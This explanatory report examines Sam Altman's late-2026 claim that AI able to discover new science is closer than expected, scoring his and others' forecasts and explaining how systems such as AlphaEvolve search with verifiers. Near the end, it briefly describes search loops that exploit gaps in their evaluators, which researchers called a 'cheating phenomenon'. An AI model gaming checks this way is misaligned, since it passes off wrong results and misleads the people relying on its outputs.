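# Sam Altman's claim that a machine for scientific discovery is closer than expected

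## What did Altman say, and what would a machine for scientific discovery be?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In November 2026, he reportedly said that artificial intelligence able to discover new science is closer than he had expected. The remark circulates as a paraphrase, without the exact wording, day or audience. It is unclear what kind of system he meant or when he had expected it, and the meaning of the claim depends heavily on both. Several other statements he made about AI and science that autumn and winter are a better guide to what he thinks, because their occasion and rough wording are on record.

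In this report, a machine for scientific discovery means an AI system that produces new, correct scientific results with little human direction. There is no agreed test for one. People who argue about whether such a machine is near often have different achievements in mind, some of which have already happened.

### OpenAI and its models

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported that on 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its change into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges other businesses to use its models. Science is a high priority for the company. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman said that OpenAI had given up good products, including the video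 generator Sora and the web browser Atlas. According to *Sam Altman最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, it wanted the staff and computing power for general-purpose intelligence, scientific discovery and infrastructure.

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not it has been released to the public. Unreleased models matter a good deal for Altman's claim because he has seen models that most of his listeners have not.

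Models like OpenAI's first learn to predict text. Much of their skill at hard problems comes from later training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This works best where scoring is easy and reliable, as it often is in mathematics and programming.

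An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, search or laboratory software. It tries something, checks the result and picks the next step. Altman has described an experiment in which 10,000 agents worked together for four days without a hierarchy or a central manager. He explained that the agents explored different paths, shared what they found, learned from one another and chose their own tasks, according to *سام ألتمان من أبوظبي* (2026), a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan (البيان).

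All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. With enough of it, a lab can run ten thousand agents on one problem for four days, which comes to about 110 years of one agent working alone. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) summarises an October interview in which Altman discussed why "test-time compute", the part a company uses to run a finished model, makes such swarms possible.

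### The remarks on record

Altman made his bluntest comparison between AI and scientists on Monday 2 November, at the opening ceremony of ADIPEC, a large energy exhibition and conference in Abu Dhabi. He said that when 2026 began, the best scientists were still mostly ahead of AI, but "now it's mostly smarter than them". *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu carried in The Express Tribune, is the source of the quotation. Altman also said that AI had been mostly unable to do many white-collar jobs, and could now mostly do many parts of them. Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of the Emirati newspaper The National, interviewed him. Gnana (2026) covered the session for the newspaper in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*, and video of it is on YouTube.

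This is a claim about ability. It depends heavily on what "mostly" means, and the reports don't specify a test or group of scientists that would make that clear. A system could outscore nearly every physicist on nearly every exam and still not come up with an experiment worth running. So the remark gives some support to the claim that a discovery machine is near, but it isn't the same claim.

According to البيان, Altman said elsewhere in the session that scientific discovery excites him more than anything else about AI, and that in recent months AI had begun to solve problems that people had been unable to solve. He also talked about new materials and better turbines as things he thinks AI can now contribute to, but he named no finished material or turbine. IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026), a commentary on the event, quotes his even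 vaguer description of AI as "a platform for scientific discovery".

Four weeks later, on 1 December, he was in Las Vegas at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, asked him what would change in 2027. "The rate of change has really been astonishing," Altman said, a line that Moore (2026) used as a headline. What Altman said about science is less clear, because the two fuller accounts differ on who makes the discoveries.

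Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency PTI, paraphrases him as saying that the company's coming models will be more intelligent than anything else people know of, and able to help advance human knowledge and discover new science. This could mean that the models make the discoveries themselves or, since "help" may apply to both verbs, that they help people make them. A longer version in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：下一代AI模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物* (2026), describes people as the discoverers. In it, the models help people extend the boundaries of engineering and scientific exploration, and Altman predicts that during 2027 people will realise that anyone with a good idea who has learned to work well with AI can make remarkable scientific discoveries. I would need the recording to know which he meant, so the safe version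 of the re:Invent claim is the weaker one, that much better models are coming and discoveries will come from using them.

He was more direct on a podcast that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December. The podcast came after the November remark, so it can't be the source, but it is the fullest statement of his view. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near*, quotes him as saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, Altman said that the current generation of models can clearly make new discoveries already. He expects the defining feature of the next generation to be that people can combine it with huge amounts of compute and some kind of data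 loop to invent things that nobody could have invented before. His examples included a very good video game, a new chip, space elevators and nanobots. He thought it would be very hard to predict the order in which such things arrive.

### Four things "discovering science" can mean

In the most modest sense, a machine for scientific discovery is an AI system that helps scientists make discoveries. It reads the literature, fixes code or suggests a calculation, and the scientist decides what to do with the output. This was routine well before Altman spoke. OpenAI's report *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) counted about 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending an average of 8.4 million weekly messages on those subjects. These figures don't show how many of the messages led to a result, or whether the result would have come anyway. "A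 platform for scientific discovery" fits this sense, as does the Chinese version of the re:Invent remarks. But if Altman meant only this in November, he was announcing something that AI already did.

A harder task for the machine is to answer a precise question that people have posed, perhaps decades ago. Altman's statement in Abu Dhabi about problems that people had failed to solve refers to this kind of task. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026) reports that he told the ADIPEC audience that OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In September OpenAI had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The result came from an internal system of about 10,000 agents, quite possibly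 in the same experiment that Altman described on stage. The Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that evaluating the work for the prize would take time. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money.

*OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) describes a further release in October, which included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much computing time certain logic puzzles must take. In this sense, AI was already discovering things before November. But a proof can be correct when hardly anyone yet knows why it works or what else it is good for. OpenAI gave the results to outside experts, whom it called shepherds, and asked them to organise groups to understand the work. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

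Outside mathematics, reasoning alone rarely settles a question. A system can propose that a certain molecule will slow a certain disease, but people then have to test the hypothesis. Altman seems clear about the difference. In an October interview with the YouTube presenter Matthew Berman, he hoped that AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, and connected this hope to AI's progress on hard mathematics. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) adds that a candidate is an early step, which must be followed by testing and review by the US drug regulator. Whether such a proposal counts as a discovery when the machine makes it, or only once the trial succeeds, is partly a matter of taste. The phrase "discover new science" doesn't specify which, though the choice changes any forecast by years.

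In the most demanding sense, a machine for scientific discovery would run a whole inquiry: pick a question worth asking, work out how to answer it, do the work and confirm the result. OpenAI has made something like this an explicit goal, which *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes as an AI that conducts original research from start to finish. As a step toward that goal, the company wanted an "AI research intern" by September 2026. This is a system that takes on research tasks under human supervision, and so works on someone else's question. Altman announced that month that OpenAI had one, as *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

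A result from the rival company Anthropic shows that AI agents can do much of a scientific inquiry without completing it. Researchers there had about 950 agents search a massive DNA database, and the agents, mostly on their own, found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. People started the search, and Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the company's experts do not know what the enzyme system does. MITテクノロジーレビュー, the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, used the episode in *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) to ask when an AI can be said to have discovered anything. AI companies present their systems as discoverers. Some critics reply that new knowledge comes from collaboration and an ever-growing set of tools, so an AI system is more like a microscope than the person using it.

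In his remarks that autumn, Altman never claimed a machine that runs whole inquiries. The closest he came was describing agents that choose their own tasks, which is less than choosing the project. Much of the disagreement about whether a discovery machine already exists is over whether choosing the problem counts as directing the work. A system that settles a famous problem after a short instruction has had very little human direction, unless choosing the problem counts, in which case mathematicians supplied a good deal of it when they worked out which questions were worth a prize.

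### How much weight his word carries

Altman knows things about OpenAI's work that his audience does not. The Navier–Stokes result came from an internal system, and anyone judging by OpenAI's public products in the summer of 2026 would have underestimated what the company could do. When he says the next models will be much better, he may well be describing something he has used. That is a good reason to take him seriously, but it also means outsiders can't check his claim.

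Altman also sells the technology he is describing. On the day he told the energy industry at ADIPEC that AI had overtaken the best scientists, Abu Dhabi announced four agreements with OpenAI, including one to use its technology across the state oil company, ADNOC. At re:Invent, OpenAI and AWS announced a large expansion of their partnership, including the sale of a new OpenAI security model through Amazon's cloud. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, reads the ADIPEC claim as marketing and recalls that people mocked OpenAI in 2025 for advertising "PhD-level" intelligence in GPT-5. But Landymore grants that the boast "sort of" came true in 2026 with Navier–Stokes.

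Altman's commercial interest explains why he keeps making such claims and is a reason to discount the vague ones, but it has little bearing on whether they are true. His record is mixed. In the August interview he admitted that he had misjudged how quickly AI would change the economy. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected a rapid upheaval in the software industry, and he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people, including himself. According to 虎嗅网, he still copies and pastes to handle his email, although he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He was wrong there about how fast people would adopt the technology, but he had been more careful about what it would be able to do. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reported that in June 2025 he bet only that agents would help to find new knowledge the following year "in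 some small ways".

In December he also called for limits on how far and how fast AI may improve itself. This suggests he isn't only selling AI, although Landymore counts the industry's warnings as part of the sales pitch too. "Mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists is too vague to check, so it makes more sense to hold him to his specific claims, such as those about proofs, which mathematicians can go through line by line no matter who is promoting them.

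## What had Altman and others expected?

The best baseline for "closer than expected" is OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, written in November 2025, a year before Altman's remark, because its forecasts give both a size and a date. OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that in 2028 and beyond it would have systems able to make "more significant discoveries", though it added that it could be wrong. Settling the Navier–Stokes problem is more than a very small discovery, and if it counts as a significant one, it came at least fifteen months early.

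Most of Altman's own forecasts are harder to check against what happened. Several have no date, and he hedged others so heavily that almost any result would have fit them.

### The forecasts of 2025

Early in 2025, Altman reportedly talked about AI fitting ten years of science into one year, and someday a hundred. Science has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody could establish whether this had happened. The answer would be very different depending on whether one counted theorems or new medicines available to patients.

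On 2 June he made a narrower bet at the Snowflake Summit, a data company's conference in San Francisco. He bet that in 2026 agents would start to help people discover new knowledge "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways", or else find solutions to difficult business problems. Solving business problems alone would have been enough to win the bet. BigDATAwire's headline gave a much bolder version, that agents would drive scientific discovery within a year.

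In the same conversation, Altman described something closer to what he seems to have meant in November 2026. He said that as agents took on longer and harder work, there would "at some point" be a scientist, "an AI agent, that can go discover new science". He called this "kind of a significant moment in the world". This forecast's wording best matches the November remark, but he gave no date for it, so it can't be judged early or late.

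Altman was a little firmer later that month in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog. He wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can "figure out novel insights" and, less confidently, that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. He also returned to the speed of science, writing that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. A decade in a month is 120 times the usual pace, but this was a hypothetical, and again he gave no date. People in AI use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Fortune (2025) inferred from the essay's title that Altman expects a slow takeoff, or at least a slowish one.

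In September, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). In a Dailymotion video, apparently of the same interview, he said that in "another couple of years", or roughly by the autumn of 2027, it would become "very plausible" for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. He said this would start to feel like something one could properly call superintelligence. He then added that he was confident of rapid progress but that it was difficult to name the month or the year.

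Altman then talked to the economist Tyler Cowen at a conference on 17 October 2025. The transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), is the fullest record of what Altman thought AI could do for science at that point. He thought GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, was the first to show "a glimmer of AI doing new science". He meant "very tiny things", such as a researcher posting that the model had come up with a new idea or been a useful collaborator on a paper. He compared this to GPT-3, where he had first seen a glimmer of a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and which was followed by a big leap with GPT-4. He said there was "a chance" that GPT-6 would be a similar leap for science and could "really do it".

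Cowen asked what the head of a laboratory should do when GPT-6 arrived. Altman suggested typing in the research questions the lab was struggling with, and said the model might offer an idea or propose an experiment to run. He was describing a very good adviser. Eleven months later OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, and nothing in Altman's answer suggests that he expected a result of that size so soon.

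At the end of October, OpenAI set goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has since said that the intern's tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is much more ambitious. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

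These are goals, and a company can set a goal it thinks it will probably miss. They are also goals for AI research. A system could become very good at designing training runs, where the experiment is a program and the result is a number, without being much use to a chemist. The goals still matter as a baseline because March 2028 is the only date OpenAI has given for a machine that would choose its own questions.

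The November statement about small and significant discoveries came about a week later. It was a company document, but the press treated it as Altman's forecast and reported it in stronger terms. Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) changed "more significant discoveries" to "major breakthroughs" and left out OpenAI's admission that it could be wrong. A reader who knew only that version would think OpenAI had been bolder than it was, and so would find its later surprise harder to understand.

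### The forecasts of 2026

OpenAI's public forecasts in 2026 varied in pace. In February Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for AI and science, hoped that AI would help people do the next 25 years of science in five. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, called this an extraordinary claim, but a fivefold speed-up is half of what Altman had talked about a year before.

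Altman reportedly predicted that scientists would make career-defining discoveries with the next models, and that AI might get through decades of theoretical physics in a few years. Both predictions go well beyond "very small discoveries", and neither is easy to check. A field often takes years to decide that a discovery made someone's career, and "the next models" can always be reinterpreted to mean later ones. The physics forecast is as hard to check as ten years of science in one, and perhaps harder, since physicists disagree about how much their theorists have achieved in recent decades.

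In the August interview with David Senra, Altman said that everyone in the industry, himself included, had been too aggressive about how soon business would change. According to 虎嗅网, he compared this to the early years of Netflix, when many people kept driving to Blockbuster, a chain of video rental shops, even though Netflix already posted DVDs to people's homes. He was somewhat glad of the delay because it would make the transition smoother. Senra mentioned a prediction by Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, that people would look back on 2026 as the year when every business was up for grabs. Altman said he would be a bit more conservative about the timing.

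He had no such regrets about the models themselves. He said they were already quite smart, but that their limited knowledge of his own situation held him back. So he had been wrong about customers, who matter much less in some sciences than in others. A proof is finished when it is correct, even if every mathematician goes on working as before, but a new drug has to get through hospitals, regulators and factories, where the inertia he described is strongest.

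In October, in his last forecast before the November remark, Altman hoped that AI would find a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years. He also expected methods like those that had worked in mathematics to help researchers in biology, materials science and energy. EconoTimes reported that future models might identify new materials if they had enough computing power and real-world data. "Hope" is a weaker word than "bet" or "expect", and a "candidate" is an easy target because drug companies have many, most of which fail. Unless Altman specifies how far the treatment must get, OpenAI will probably be able to point to something by the end of 2028.

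The table shows the status of each prediction when Altman spoke in November 2026. "Early" means the predicted event happened before the date he or OpenAI had given.

| Forecast | Made | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI quickly overturns the software industry | 2023 | Missed, as he said himself |
| Ten years of science in one, someday a hundred | Early 2025 | Too vague: no date and no unit |
| Agents help to find new knowledge in 2026, in small ways | June 2025 | Met easily |
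| Systems with novel insights, likely in 2026 | June 2025 | Met |
| Discoveries that people can't make alone, "very plausible" in a couple of years | September 2025 | Arguably early, in mathematics |
| "A chance" that GPT-6 can really do science | October 2025 | Too vague: "a chance" can't fail |
| AI research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | October 2025 | Not yet due |
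| "Very small discoveries" in 2026 | November 2025 | Met, and far exceeded |
| "More significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | November 2025 | Early, in mathematics |
| Career-defining discoveries with the next models | 2026 | Too vague |
| Decades of theoretical physics in a few years | 2026 | Too vague, and not yet due |
| Candidate treatment for a major disease in a couple of years | October 2026 | Not yet due |

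The entry about discoveries that people can't make alone is only "arguably" early because nobody can show that people would never have settled Navier–Stokes alone. Mathematicians had tried and failed for a long time, which is strong evidence that the problem was hard, but they have eventually solved plenty of other old problems.

### Did the November remark move a date?

There's no sign that OpenAI changed its target date. Altman's remark, as reported, gives no new date and doesn't mention an old one. In September, after the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI restated its goal of an automated AI researcher and kept the date at March 2028. It claimed "strong progress", which is compatible with reaching the goal sooner, but if it had changed its mind about the timing, it could have said so then.

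Altman had also said much the same thing before. At the Snowflake Summit in June 2025, he talked about models that could take in all the context a person wanted to give them, use every tool, reason brilliantly and work reliably on their own. "I don't know if I thought that would feel so close," he said, "but it feels really close." At the time, about 17 months before the November remark, the most he would bet on for the following year was agents helping in small ways. So outsiders can't learn much about when something will arrive from his feeling that it is surprisingly close.

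In early December, after the November remark, Altman said that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). These figures are exactly ten times the 10 and 100 he gave in early 2025. The revision may be smaller than that suggests, because he named computing power and institutions as limits on the speed-up, and he had already imagined a decade of research in a month in his 2025 essay. He gave no date for any of these figures, so he may have changed his mind only about how far the speed-up will eventually go, not about when it will start.

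Most likely, Altman was reporting surprise, and the surprise was reasonable. He had told Cowen to expect an adviser, and OpenAI had told the public to expect very small discoveries. Within a year the company had a result on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But his early forecasts are a poor guide to how surprised he was, because a bet that something will happen "at least in some small ways" gives only a minimum, and he may have privately expected far more. The mathematical result also can't show that a treatment or a new material is closer than he had thought, and he has given no earlier date for either that has since proved too late.

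### How other forecasters did

Many others had also expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. In March 2025, he had argued that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) would arrive by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI executives. When he revisited the piece in October 2026, he decided that he had underestimated the rate of progress.

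By Todd's scoring, the general public and the superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that assuming their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

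The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP and estimated that AI would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, nearly his 2030 figure more than three years early.

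Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he misjudged the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% should later double from 10% to 20%, rather than rise from 10% to 12%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often set his forecast about halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster progress did last.

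Progress on other measures also beat most forecasts. The research group METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year, which seemed on track. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July.

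Forecasters did much better in a different survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were too low on a test of simple computer use, where they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but otherwise they did well. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for 2026, so the claim about "almost everyone" depends a good deal on whose forecasts are counted, and also on the year. The FrontierMath score took until the end of 2025 to reach 40%, then rose another 54 points in about nine months. Someone who had judged 2025 correctly could still have been astonished by 2026, and this may be roughly what happened to Altman.

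The gap was widest for the kind of result he was talking about. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought that AI might get good at hard problems with known answers long before it had new insights, but in mathematics the delay turned out to be short. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

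Altman's forecasts were wrong in both directions. He expected businesses to change faster than they did, and he and OpenAI expected important discoveries later than they came. An average over the two could easily come out a little too optimistic, so company leaders could be slightly too optimistic overall even though Altman was surprised by how close discovery was. Todd found a similar split outside the companies. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, but they were badly wrong about mathematics.

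OpenAI's low forecast seems more likely to have been an honest mistake than a cynical attempt to set a target it could beat. The cynical explanation is possible, since a company that promises very small discoveries and then settles Navier–Stokes looks very good. But OpenAI had announced its goal of an automated AI researcher only days earlier, which a company trying to keep expectations down wouldn't do. The researchers who answered 2054 had no product to promote, and they were wrong by far more.

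This also limits the use of Todd's rule of thumb. Someone who applied it to OpenAI's "2028 and beyond", allowing up to three times as long as the company said, would have expected significant discoveries between 2028 and 2032, but the first came after ten months. For Altman's treatment candidate, the rule gives a range from late 2028 to late 2032. It may well be the better guide there, because a laboratory can't test a molecule as quickly as a computer can check a proof.

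## How does an AI system find something new?

Most AI systems that discover things work by guessing and checking. Someone states a problem, and a model reasons about it and proposes candidate answers, sometimes many thousands. A verifier then scores the candidates. The verifier decides whether a proposed result is right, and may be a proof checker, a test of a program, an experiment or a human expert. The system throws most candidates away, keeps the good ones and has the model vary them. After many rounds, a person or another model writes up what is left.

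An AI model could prove a new theorem even though it can be confidently wrong, because with a good verifier to check its attempts, it only has to be right occasionally.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The system is now old. It ran on Gemini 2.0, and by November 2026 Google's researchers were using Gemini 4. But *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its main loop, and many newer systems have the same basic parts.

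The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle in which you draw 50 dots and join as many pairs as possible without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The starting program might draw a few lines at random. The evaluator runs each program, counts the lines in its drawing and takes off points for forbidden shapes.

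AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model replies with a change to the code, giving the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the change, which produces a new program.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
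6. The new program goes into the database with its score, and later rounds can build on it.

Searching for a short program that makes a drawing, rather than for the drawing itself, tends to steer away from mediocre answers, because the best answers to such puzzles often have a short description in code and most mediocre ones don't. For harder problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model could then start a lightweight search through millions of candidates.

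The database keeps a variety of programs, because keeping only the highest scorers could leave the search stuck on small variations of one idea. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, explains that the database ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity, and deletes some when it is full. AlphaEvolve also used two models, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. Using only the strong model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheaper one, possibly because the cheaper model's odder suggestions added variety.

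AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that took fewer and could also be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. It started with a standard program for this kind of numerical search and made it much better through 15 changes. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers, so the method is exact and anyone can confirm it with algebra.

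Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, though some gains were tiny, such as lowering one record from 0.380926 to 0.380924. To test whether building on earlier successes mattered, they gave the model the same starting program every time. The results were clearly worse, so AlphaEvolve was doing more than asking a good model the same question many times.

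Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and their co-authors Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner concluded that AlphaEvolve was very good at finding things already within reach of current mathematics that nobody had spent the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight. This was a fair judgement of AlphaEvolve in November 2025, but not of the whole approach. Ten months later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, which came from thousands of agents rather than a database of short programs.

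Others soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on Google's secrets. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. A year after AlphaEvolve's launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses including chip design, reading DNA more accurately and planning the flow of power through electricity grids. These are mostly improvements to software, measured by a number that the system tries to raise or lower.

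### How training and computing power help

An AlphaEvolve run improves the database but doesn't change the model. Reinforcement learning uses similar ingredients to improve the model itself. If a model solves a mathematics problem in three attempts out of 100, training makes the reasoning in those three a little more likely. Over a huge number of problems, the model learns habits that also help with questions nobody has answered, such as trying small cases first or going back when an argument fails.

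This needs problems whose answers are easy to check and that the model can sometimes solve. If all 100 attempts fail, training has no successful attempt to make more likely. ThetaEvolve combines the two methods by letting the model keep learning while it works on an open problem.

A company can also use more computing power when it runs the finished model, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it try more often. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. If better training raises the success rate to 10%, 48 attempts are enough for the same 99.3% chance.

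This depends on the attempts being independent. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, all 500 attempts may fail for the same reason, and further attempts will probably fail too. In the worst case, where the attempts all succeed or all fail together, 500 are no better than one. Designers therefore try to make attempts differ by mixing models or keeping unusual programs in the database.

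Georgiev and colleagues found that running 20 searches in parallel beat a known mathematical record much sooner than running two, but took more calls to the model in total. On that fairly easy problem, a cheap model could beat the record for a few dollars if they ran it enough times. On a harder one, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More attempts can partly make up for a weaker model, but apparently not on every problem.

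By 2026 many systems used teams of agents, which can divide a problem among themselves. In August, Google (2026) described Teamwork, a framework in which agents propose ideas, criticise one another's work and try again for hours or days. Google credits it with solving seven open problems. DeepMind's agents for designing quantum programs imitated human science more closely. Kohli (2026) reports in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* that the agents shared results through wikis and discussed ideas at organised conferences.

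Sharing results makes the agents' attempts less independent. A useful partial result reaches every agent quickly, but so does a mistake. If 10,000 agents all rely on one false lemma, all their results may be wrong, so a team needs good checking even more than a lone agent does.

### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

One success in 500 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Even with a fairly good verifier, most of the ideas it accepts can be wrong, because wrong ideas far outnumber right ones.

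Suppose a system produces 10,000 candidates and 1% of them, or 100, are true. The verifier accepts every true candidate, but also 5% of the 9,900 false ones, or 495. It therefore passes 595 candidates, only 17% of which are true. A perfect proof checker would pass just the 100 true ones.

The table shows how this changes with the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the checking.

| True candidates out of 10,000 | Verifier | Candidates passed | Share of those that are true |
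|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Accepts 5% of false ones | 595 | 17% |
| 10 | Accepts 5% of false ones | about 510 | 2% |
| 100 | Two independent checks, each accepting 5% of false ones | about 125 | 80% |
| 100 | Perfect | 100 | 100% |

The result in the second row is a problem for ambitious projects because harder questions usually have fewer true candidates. The same verifier is therefore less useful where a discovery would be most valuable. A second check helps a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two copies of one model reading the same argument may well miss the same error.

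In practice, the results can be worse than the table suggests. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that false candidates pass at random, but a search loop keeps whatever scores well, so it tends to find the verifier's weak spots and build on them. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly and called it a "cheating phenomenon". For example, some of their problems required a function to stay positive everywhere, but a program can directly test a function at only a limited number of points. A function that dips below zero between those points still gets a full score. When a verifier has gaps like this, adding computing power can simply produce more candidates that exploit them.

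Where no exact test exists, a model can act as the verifier. In February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described Aletheia, a mathematics agent in which one part writes a solution, another checks it for flaws in ordinary language, and the first revises it. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saved the researchers who used it some time. This kind of checking can be applied to any written argument, but it is much closer to the 5% verifier than to the perfect one.

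All this suggests that AI will make discoveries first in fields where results can be checked quickly and exactly, most obviously mathematics and programming. Novikov and colleagues excluded problems that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope because the loop couldn't score them. In materials science, DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 380,000 stable new materials, but as Kohli (2026) acknowledges in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, people still have to make the promising ones and test them in a laboratory. A system can therefore propose excellent candidates long before people finish testing them.

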